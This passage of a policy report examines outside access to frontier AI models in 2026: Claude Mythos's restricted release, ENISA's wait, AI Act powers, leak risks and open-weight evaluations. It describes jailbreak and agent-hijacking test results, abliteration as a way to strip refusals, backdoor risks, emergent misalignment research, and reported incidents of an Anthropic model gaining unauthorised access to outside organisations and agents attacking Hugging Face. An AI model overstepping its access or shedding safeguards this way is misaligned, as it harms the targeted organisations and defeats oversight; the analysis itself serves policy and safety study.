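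Both governments could publish a short record for every model they test. It would list which version the testers had and for how long, whether the safeguards were on, what level of danger they found, and whether the company released the model against their advice. The December report already gives most of this for GPT-6.2 Astra. The governments could leave out attack methods and trade secrets, and an agency that found something too dangerous to describe could still disclose that it had objected.

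## Claude Mythos: restricted release and the authorities left waiting

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic chose not to sell it to the public and instead gave it to selected organisations, including the British testing institute. The European Union regulates Anthropic's models under the AI Act, but no EU agency was confirmed to be testing a version of Mythos until September.

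### The first recipients

Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that about 50 businesses and organisations got early access through a scheme Anthropic called Project Glasswing. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* describes the first users as mainly American, including government agencies, companies and several banks. Most of the world's governments, researchers and journalists had to rely on what Anthropic and its chosen partners told them.

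Anthropic's researchers believed that Mythos could give hackers a major advantage. Defenders have to write and test a repair for each flaw, then install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs to find only one machine without the repair. Anthropic therefore wanted to give the people who run critical software a head start before similar models became widely available. By June, Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws that the software's makers hadn't known about, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*.

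The head start was short. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities. Keeping Mythos from an overseer protects the public less once a rival has a similar model.

Companies have released models in stages since at least 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in steps because it worried about disinformation. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, but asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access. Anthropic set the tiers in April, but by July the American government was largely doing so.

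### How Washington came to choose the recipients

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, yet Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that other agencies were trying to get the model. When Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations to the scheme, government officials objected on security grounds. Futurism, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, adds that one source worried that more users might leave less computing power for the government's own use of Mythos, a concern that would apply equally to a harmless model.

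On 2 June the White House published an executive order that set up a voluntary preview to let the government see the most capable models before any other trusted partner. A classified threshold determines which models the preview covers. Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos the same day, and Glasswing later grew to about 200 organisations.

A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5, a more restricted version of its new Mythos 5, for general use. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The government was concerned about a reported way to bypass the safeguards, and about misuse by military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. In response, Anthropic shut off both models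 for every customer.

Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the administration did not reveal how it would vet these organizations. Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

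The government lifted the export restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general sale, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. In mid-July CNBC reported that the White House was also taking over decisions about who could join Glasswing and OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies now needed approval for their partner lists through a new government programme, Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

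The rules have loosened since then, at least officially. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 in November and invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for it. The public can buy Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong safeguards in those fields. It is unclear whether the White House still has to approve each recipient of Mythos.

Government control of a restricted release stops the company from picking only friendly examiners, but a government can have favourites too. There is no public evidence that the White House has excluded an organisation for being critical. However, because the criteria are secret, an excluded organisation would find it very hard to prove that this was the reason.

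### ENISA's wait for access

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises European governments and institutions on protecting their systems. In the spring Anthropic declined to meet ENISA and members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its new model in a letter from George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for the company.

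Commission officials went to San Francisco in late May to ask for access to Mythos. Anthropic told the Commission that weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June. However, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

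On 10 September, just over 100 days after the offer, the Commission announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then the British institute had been working with Mythos models for months. ENISA still did not have the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

In July, however, Euronews (2026) reported that ENISA had already gained restricted access through Glasswing. Euronews may have counted Anthropic's offer as access, or ENISA may have had limited use of an earlier version. The Commission's September statement is better evidence of when ENISA got Mythos 5.

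Anthropic, the American government and the EU all contributed to the delay. The export ban lasted 18 days, less than a fifth of the wait, but Mythos 5 was still restricted to approved Americans after the ban ended. The EU also had to set up its own secure arrangements before it could use the model. According to heise online, which cites the *Financial Times*, another issue was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos.

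That was a reasonable thing to argue about, because if ENISA asked Mythos to examine a government network, its requests could contain a list of the network's unrepaired weaknesses. ENISA couldn't avoid this by running the model on its own machines, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2, because Anthropic does not release Mythos's weights.

Without access to the model, ENISA could not check Anthropic's claims about it or try it on software that European public bodies depend on. The agency therefore could not tell governments from its own experience how quickly an attacker with a similar model might break in, or which repairs to make first. It had to rely on the companies' reports and the British institute's published tests.

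ENISA did have other AI models, though. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency had previously received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it also got GPT-6 Astra. European users also benefited whenever an American company with Mythos fixed software they used. Nobody has shown that a particular attack on Europe succeeded because ENISA lacked Mythos. The clearest loss was independent knowledge of the model during months when European governments had to decide how seriously to take it.

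Even with access, ENISA is mainly a user of Mythos. Anthropic allows it to use the model only for defence, and the Commission's AI Office, not ENISA, is responsible for enforcing the AI Act.

### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The AI Office can examine a model without joining Glasswing. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including frontier models. The rules had already applied for a year. During that time the AI Office received information from the companies and discussed their handling of risks with them, but it could not punish a company for refusing.

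*Article 91* lets the European Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, including descriptions of how it trained and tested the model, and any other information needed to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible if the reply is misleading.

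Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the answers under Article 91 are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It must first consult a board of national representatives. It can then demand access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

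This could go well beyond black-box access, but the article doesn't name weights or activations, so a company might argue that an API is enough. Source code also reveals less about an AI model than about ordinary software, because most of what the model has learned is in its weights.

A company that refuses either kind of request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes informal talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

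The Commission soon went beyond talks. In late August, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

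In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests, which concerned the attack on Hugging Face and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen said the office's questions covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

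*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission has used its power to demand information, but there is no public sign that it has used Article 92 to gain access to a model. It has announced no fine in these cases.

The requests cover some subjects that OpenAI excluded from METR and Redwood's investigation, including security. OpenAI can't lawfully give the Commission a misleading answer, but the public may never see its answer.

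Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty is that the Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. Mythos 5.1 raises a similar question, because Anthropic initially offered it only to Americans. If the Act doesn't cover such models, a company could avoid European examination of its most dangerous model by not selling it in Europe, even though the model might still harm Europeans.

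The Commission also lacks testers. It expects a new EU evaluation capacity to start in 2027, according to a European Commission (2026) press release. Until then it could hire outside experts, but they are scarce. RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Withholding access has carried a legal risk since August, but the office still needs people who know how to use that access.

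The US government could create a more serious conflict. An order like the one in June would forbid Anthropic to show its model to a European inspector, while Article 92 could require it to do so. The only reason the two didn't conflict in June is that the Commission's powers had not yet started. If they ever do conflict, Anthropic would probably obey the US government, which can shut down its whole business, and European fines would punish the company for that government's decision.

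### Leaks, theft and copying

Giving outsiders a powerful model creates risks. Anthropic investigated a possible case of unauthorised access to Mythos when only its early partners were supposed to have it. In the RUSI report *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the clearest example of a leak after vetted access is Meta's LLaMA model. Meta gave it to approved researchers in February 2023, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

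Most users of Mythos don't pose quite that risk, because they send requests to a model they cannot download. Someone who steals a user's password can misuse the model until Anthropic notices and closes the account, but doesn't get a permanent copy.

Attackers steal passwords and access tokens, often through a supplier. In August 2025 they took tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce, and used them to extract large volumes of data. Suppliers also expose information by mistake. A contractor working on Anthropic's models left a folder of guidance about which websites to use in fine-tuning open on the internet, although nobody reported any malicious use of it.

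An outsider can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything. In distillation, someone sends a model a very large number of requests and trains another model to imitate the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. The accusation concerned misuse of OpenAI's ordinary API, so DeepSeek would not have needed special access.

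Distillation can look like a thorough audit because both take many queries. A company that limits queries to prevent copying may therefore also prevent auditors from measuring a fairness gap reliably. It could instead check what the auditor asks, since a rival would learn very little from the model's answers to thousands of nearly identical loan applications.

Insiders are another danger, and keeping outsiders away would not stop them. American prosecutors, for example, charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software that Google uses to train its models.

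Some of the worst documented misuse also involved products on general sale. A criminal used Anthropic's Claude Code in an operation that may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. RUSI mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model against about 30 targets. These cases support restricting who can use a powerful model, but they provide little evidence about the danger of giving vetted examiners access.

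Of these cases, only LLaMA involved a model that leaked after its developer gave it to approved researchers. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples don't necessarily come from outside evaluations and that companies disclose few incidents. The record is therefore too limited to show how often evaluators leak, and the lack of known cases doesn't prove that giving them access is safe.

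### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues tried to replace the general fear of leaks with a specific account of what each kind of access makes possible. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, governments and elsewhere. Google supported the project financially. The resulting matrix has a row for each kind of access and a column for each risk.

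A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps considerably, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where Hurel and colleagues saw no relevant risk.

| What the outsider can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
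|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries and see answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | Medium |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| See training data | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| See internal test results | – | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
| Use the machines that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

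Every kind of access carries some risk, but the risks differ. Letting outsiders change a model's internals is the most dangerous overall, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor that affects everyone who later uses that copy. A company can reduce this danger by giving the evaluator a separate copy and deleting it afterwards. Nobody can alter a model by reading internal test results, but a leaked list of known weaknesses could help an attacker.

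The ratings describe how much a kind of access would help someone cause harm, not how likely anyone is to try. They are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The matrix also doesn't compare the evaluator with an ordinary customer. Sending queries is rated "high" for getting round safeguards, but if the model is already on sale, anyone with a subscription can try that, so one more evaluator adds almost nothing to the risk. An evaluator adds more risk with Mythos, because the public can't use it.

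For each risk, Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual precautions. To prevent theft, evaluators would work with the weights on secure hardware that doesn't let them take a copy. Companies would screen evaluators' staff, log their sessions and require them to destroy data afterwards. Logins would require two-factor authentication and expire automatically so that nobody could use them after the evaluation. Evaluators would have to report a dangerous capability to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and researchers acting in good faith would get legal protection.

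Some of these precautions could also weaken scrutiny. Session records help a company detect copying, but they also show it what an evaluator suspects. If the company approves access only to what an evaluator "needs to know", it can steer the evaluator away from something embarrassing. An independent custodian could hold the records and open them only when there was evidence of a leak. That would cost more and add another organisation to secure, but it would keep the company from using the records to monitor the evaluator.

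Hurel and colleagues deliberately left regulators out of the matrix. A regulator's staff usually have a legal duty of confidentiality, which should make careless disclosure less likely. But a regulator that collects secrets from every major AI company would be a very attractive target for foreign spies.

### What one more overseer adds to the risk

The size of the list affects the case for keeping an overseer off it. Suppose each organisation with access has an independent probability *p* of a serious leak in a year. With *n* organisations, the probability of at least one leak is

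1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, an invented figure, 50 organisations have about a 39% chance of at least one leak, and 200 have about an 87% chance. Adding one overseer to the 200 raises that chance by about 0.13 percentage points and the expected number of leaks from 2.00 to 2.01. If the overseer attracts more spies and is five times as likely to leak as the average bank, the expected number rises to 2.05.

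Organisations don't all have the same risk, and a leak of weights would be far worse than a stolen password. But the calculation shows why it is hard to justify excluding ENISA on security grounds if it uses the same interface and takes the same precautions as the other members, since the scheme has about 200 members and most of the risk comes from the others. Many of them want Mythos to protect their own systems and have no duty to tell the public what they learn about the model.

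The case for access is weaker when an overseer wants to be among the first five recipients or wants the weights. An early recipient could reveal flaws before anyone has repaired them, and a stolen copy of the weights could never be recalled. In those cases a company can reasonably insist on secure hardware or a visit to its offices. It has less reason to refuse access altogether, because an overseer who never sees the model can't tell if the company's account of it is wrong.

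Exclusion also has political drawbacks. RUSI argues that the June order showed America's allies that they could lose a frontier model overnight, and that restrictions like these may push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models. If that happens, the controls could reduce American influence over how the rest of the world uses AI.

The Commission responded in July with a plan for more predictable access. In it, the Commission complains that access depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions", but the plan has no legal force, according to The Record. The Commission and ENISA are supposed to finish a blueprint for access to advanced cyber models by the end of 2026, along with a secure platform for testing them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* also describes proposals for joint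 purchasing by member states and "contingency measures" in case a company or foreign government withdraws a model.

A second American supplier would be a poor backup, because the same government could cut off both. ENISA could keep a capable open-weight model on its own machines, as Hugging Face recommends. That would let it continue its defensive work, but it couldn't use the model to find out what Mythos can do.

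## Open-weight models: what open release reveals and what it risks

ENISA needed Anthropic's agreement to test Mythos, and for part of 2026 Anthropic needed the American government's agreement. By contrast, an agency, a newspaper or a student with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it without asking anyone. So can a criminal, and in either case the company that made the model may never find out.

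### Testing without permission

A company can change a hosted model without renaming it, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different model. Downloaded weights stay the same. Researchers can also publish a checksum, a short code computed from the weights file that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer can then confirm that they tested its model and not a modified copy.

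Examiners who run a model on their own machines can also test it without the developer's involvement. The developer can't swap the answers, as the dishonest developer did in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, and has no editorial control, because the examiners never signed an access agreement.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the American testing centre evaluated an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent no queries to Z.ai. A badly configured model can look weaker than it is, so CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Without a prompt that Z.ai supplied, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests, so anyone who repeats a test needs the settings as well as the weights.

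Outsiders can also study how an open-weight model works inside. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues investigated emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. They fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen on harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, and found a pattern in its activations that accompanied the misbehaviour. Removing the pattern while the model ran largely stopped the misbehaviour, and removing a pattern taken from one version also worked on versions trained on different data.

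That suggests a shared mechanism that developers could monitor. The researchers caused the fault themselves, so it may be tidier than one that arises by accident. They could not have done the work through an ordinary chatbot account, because they had to read and alter the activations.

### The American evaluations of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' login details. When CAISI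 used a common jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the censorship remains when people run the weights themselves, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot be the whole cause. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English. A newsroom that tested it only in English would have missed most of the problem.

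CAISI's spring 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro checked DeepSeek's claims about the model's ability. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) put it level with one about eight months old. CAISI had reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, so a faulty set-up probably doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek had chosen which tests to report, while CAISI committed to a list of tests in advance and included some that are not public. V4 Pro scored 44% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60% on one of these non-public tests, which involves rewriting software in another programming language and whose questions DeepSeek could not have used in training.

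CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2's ability to carry out cyberattacks, its resistance to hijacking and its safeguards, none of which Z.ai had reported on. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on part of the Chrome browser. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, although it resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese models in the test.

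In comparing safeguards, CAISI tested the American models with the companies' filters on, as customers get them, and the Chinese models with no filters added, as they would be on a user's own machine. This fairly compares what people can obtain, but it doesn't show how well Z.ai protects its own hosted service, which CAISI did not test.

CAISI printed Z.ai's claims beside its own results but published no replies from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. It is unclear whether any of the three companies changed a model because of the findings, and CAISI has no power to make them do so. The American government also had a political interest in the results. Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Outsiders can run the public tests on the same weights instead of relying on Lutnick, but they can't repeat the private tests.

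CAISI depends on American companies' goodwill to see their unreleased models, but it can test DeepSeek's open weights without the company's cooperation. It can therefore publish a harsh report on DeepSeek without losing access. A company that keeps its weights private avoids much of this scrutiny, which gives developers a reason not to release them.

### Training data and company records

Nobody can reconstruct a full list of a model's training data from its weights, which matters in the dispute over distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models.

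Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's explanation of how its V3 base model might have learned from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it trained the model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denies deliberately including such answers in one phase of the training. A DeepSeek model could sound like ChatGPT whether or not DeepSeek included those answers deliberately, so an investigator would need the training data and the account records to find out which happened.

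Other developers disclose even less. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a description of the model for people who want to run it, lists the method of collecting training data as "Undisclosed". *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

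The best available comparison of open and closed developers is from December 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to how people use their models. Five of the companies release the weights of their main model: IBM (95 points), AI21 Labs (66), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26). Their average is

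(95 + 66 + 32 + 31 + 26) ÷ 5 = 50

The eight closed developers score about 35 on average. Open developers therefore disclose more on average, but only because of the high scores of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues consider the most prominent open developers, average about 30.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that only IBM gives outsiders enough detail to reproduce its training data. In the index it describes, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored zero on disclosing how people use their models, what effects the models have and how the companies monitor problems after release. This is partly a result of open release, since a developer can't track what people do with downloaded copies, but it could still report on its own hosted service. The index didn't score Moonshot or Z.ai.

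Open weights also reveal nothing about the models a company does not release. OpenAI has published an open-weight model, gpt-oss, but an auditor who studied it would have learned nothing about the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If it does, foreign examiners may be able to study only less advanced ones.

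### Removing safeguards

Soligo and colleagues used access to a model's internals to stop it misbehaving, but people can also use this kind of access to stop a model from refusing requests. In a technique called abliteration, they give the model requests it refuses and requests it accepts, find the pattern in its activations that separates the two, and edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. The model then answers requests it would have refused, and usually keeps most of its other abilities.

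The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its built-in safeguards in place, so it describes its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

A developer also can't repair copies that other people hold. If Anthropic learns of a new way around Claude's safeguards, it can change the hosted model for every customer. DeepSeek can publish a better model, but agents that businesses built on an old one will remain easy to hijack until the businesses replace that model. Open release can therefore harm careless users as well as help criminals.

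Nobody can monitor what people do with a model on their own machines, so most evidence of misuse has to come from the victims. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that someone broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, exposing the personal data of at least 68,000 people, including incomes and borrowing histories.

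The security firm CrowdStrike linked the attacks to a Chinese-speaking hacker, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The hacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automatically searches for ways into a network. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) lists the AI models as DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6. The hacker also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

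The case is good evidence that criminals use models from the main Chinese open-weight developers, but weaker evidence that open release made the attack possible. The hacker also used American products. It is also unclear whether the Chinese models ran on the hacker's own machines or on a hosted service, whose owner could have noticed the attack and closed the account. Hosting doesn't prevent such crimes either, as the earlier misuse of Claude Code against at least 17 organisations showed.

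### How far open models lag behind

The danger of an open release depends partly on how far the model trails the closed models people can already use. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated this gap at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI compared GLM-5.2, which came out in June, with older American models. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

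These estimates differ because they use different tests and because a single new release can close much of the gap. The gap may also be smaller for particular skills. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an unnamed American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

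Four to six months is long enough for defenders with access to a closed model to repair many of the weaknesses it has found. The delay is much less reassuring for organisations that companies did not give access, because they get a comparable model at the same time as criminals.

### Marginal risk

An open-weight model that helps people write phishing emails may add little danger if they can already get the same help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that the debate should concern marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools:

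marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

To estimate how much risk an open model adds, an assessor names a specific threat and works out how common the harm already is and how well existing defences contain it. The assessor then looks for evidence that the model increases the harm, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier research on the misuse of open models, including for cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation. They found that most of the studies had not made the full comparison, so the evidence was insufficient to say how much risk open models added.

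Open models have become far more capable since 2024. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports how models performed in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17 and took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models completed the attack in six and seven of ten attempts.

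Suppose that every year 1,000 unskilled criminals each try to break into one small, badly defended company, and that 1% succeed with existing tools. The table covers four successive open releases. The 10% and 60% figures come from the simulated network, and the others are invented.

| Open release | Success rate before | Success rate after | Extra break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that mostly gives advice | 1% | 1.1% | 1 |
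| A model that sometimes completes an attack alone | 1.1% | 10% | 89 |
| A rival's equally capable model | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| A model as good as the best closed ones | 10% | 60% | 500 |

The numbers are very uncertain, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and the testers gave the models initial access to it.

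Still, the example shows why a finding of low marginal risk in 2024 can't settle the question for a model released in 2026. It also shows that the most capable model doesn't always add the most risk. The rival's model in the third row is far more dangerous than the one in the first, but it adds no risk because criminals already have an equivalent model. In practice, a second model might still add some risk, for instance by being cheaper to run.

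That is a problem for anyone who uses marginal risk to decide on releases one at a time. If ten developers in turn each raise the success rate by one percentage point, each adds only 10 break-ins and may reasonably call its contribution small, but together they add 100. An assessor can guard against this by also comparing each new model with the tools available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

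The "without" side of the formula also includes closed models. If their safeguards work well, an equally capable open model adds more risk, because it gives criminals capabilities they couldn't otherwise get. The "with" side should include the benefits to defenders, such as Hugging Face's use of GLM 5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems. If a release prevents more break-ins than it causes, its marginal risk is negative.

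### The American dispute over Chinese models

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 intensified a debate in the Trump administration over banning Chinese open models. According to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published an open letter against such restrictions, arguing that open models strengthen security and speed up innovation. Meta, Microsoft and later OpenAI signed the letter.

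Anthropic did not sign the letter. Dario Amodei also opposed a ban, which he called protectionist and ineffective. But he rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. He preferred limits on selling chips to China, action against distillation, and stronger safety testing for both open and closed models.

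Most of the participants had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and companies that build products on other firms' models want cheap ones. Closed developers gain if the government hinders their open competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that David Sacks and other critics see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest firms. These interests don't make either side wrong, but they are a reason to check each side's evidence.

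Another argument against Chinese models doesn't depend on cyberattacks. The House Homeland Security Committee compares them to Huawei network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Companies can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products, so customers may not know they are using it.

The comparison is only partly convincing. A downloaded model doesn't send data back to its developer, and a company can often replace it more easily than a phone mast. But a model could contain a backdoor that ordinary tests would miss, and few buyers have the skill to look for one.

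By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a milder approach, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November the Republican chairmen of the two House committees went further. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, build an American alternative, and have the government evaluate Chinese models systematically.

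A general ban on Chinese models would damage outside scrutiny. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to them would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can modify and study them more freely than closed models. The ban would stop researchers from using the models without stopping hackers abroad. The chairmen's narrower proposal would do less harm, but it would need an exemption for testing. Otherwise, a university with a federal contract to look for backdoors in Chinese models might not be allowed to run them.

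### Delayed release and filtered training data

A developer can offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, launching the hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planning to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint assessment on 23 July, so the public had a warning before the planned release. But the institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and neither could have stopped the release if the results had been worse.

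A delay of several months would do more. The developer could watch how people misused the hosted version, and defenders could use that version to find and repair weaknesses. The marginal risk would probably fall, since other companies would release comparable models in the meantime. The delay would weaken outside scrutiny somewhat, because outsiders could examine each model's internals only after many people had started using it. A developer could reduce that loss by letting a few examiners study the weights on secure machines during the delay.

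Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards after training, and filtering didn't reduce their unrelated abilities.

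The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so a criminal with the right documents or a search tool could get around the filtering. Filtering also works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses without ruining a model's general usefulness, but a model that can't find faults in software is also bad at programming.

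Most open developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders would have to take a company's word that it had filtered the data properly. With the weights, they could at least measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

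## Journalists and public bodies that use AI in their own oversight work

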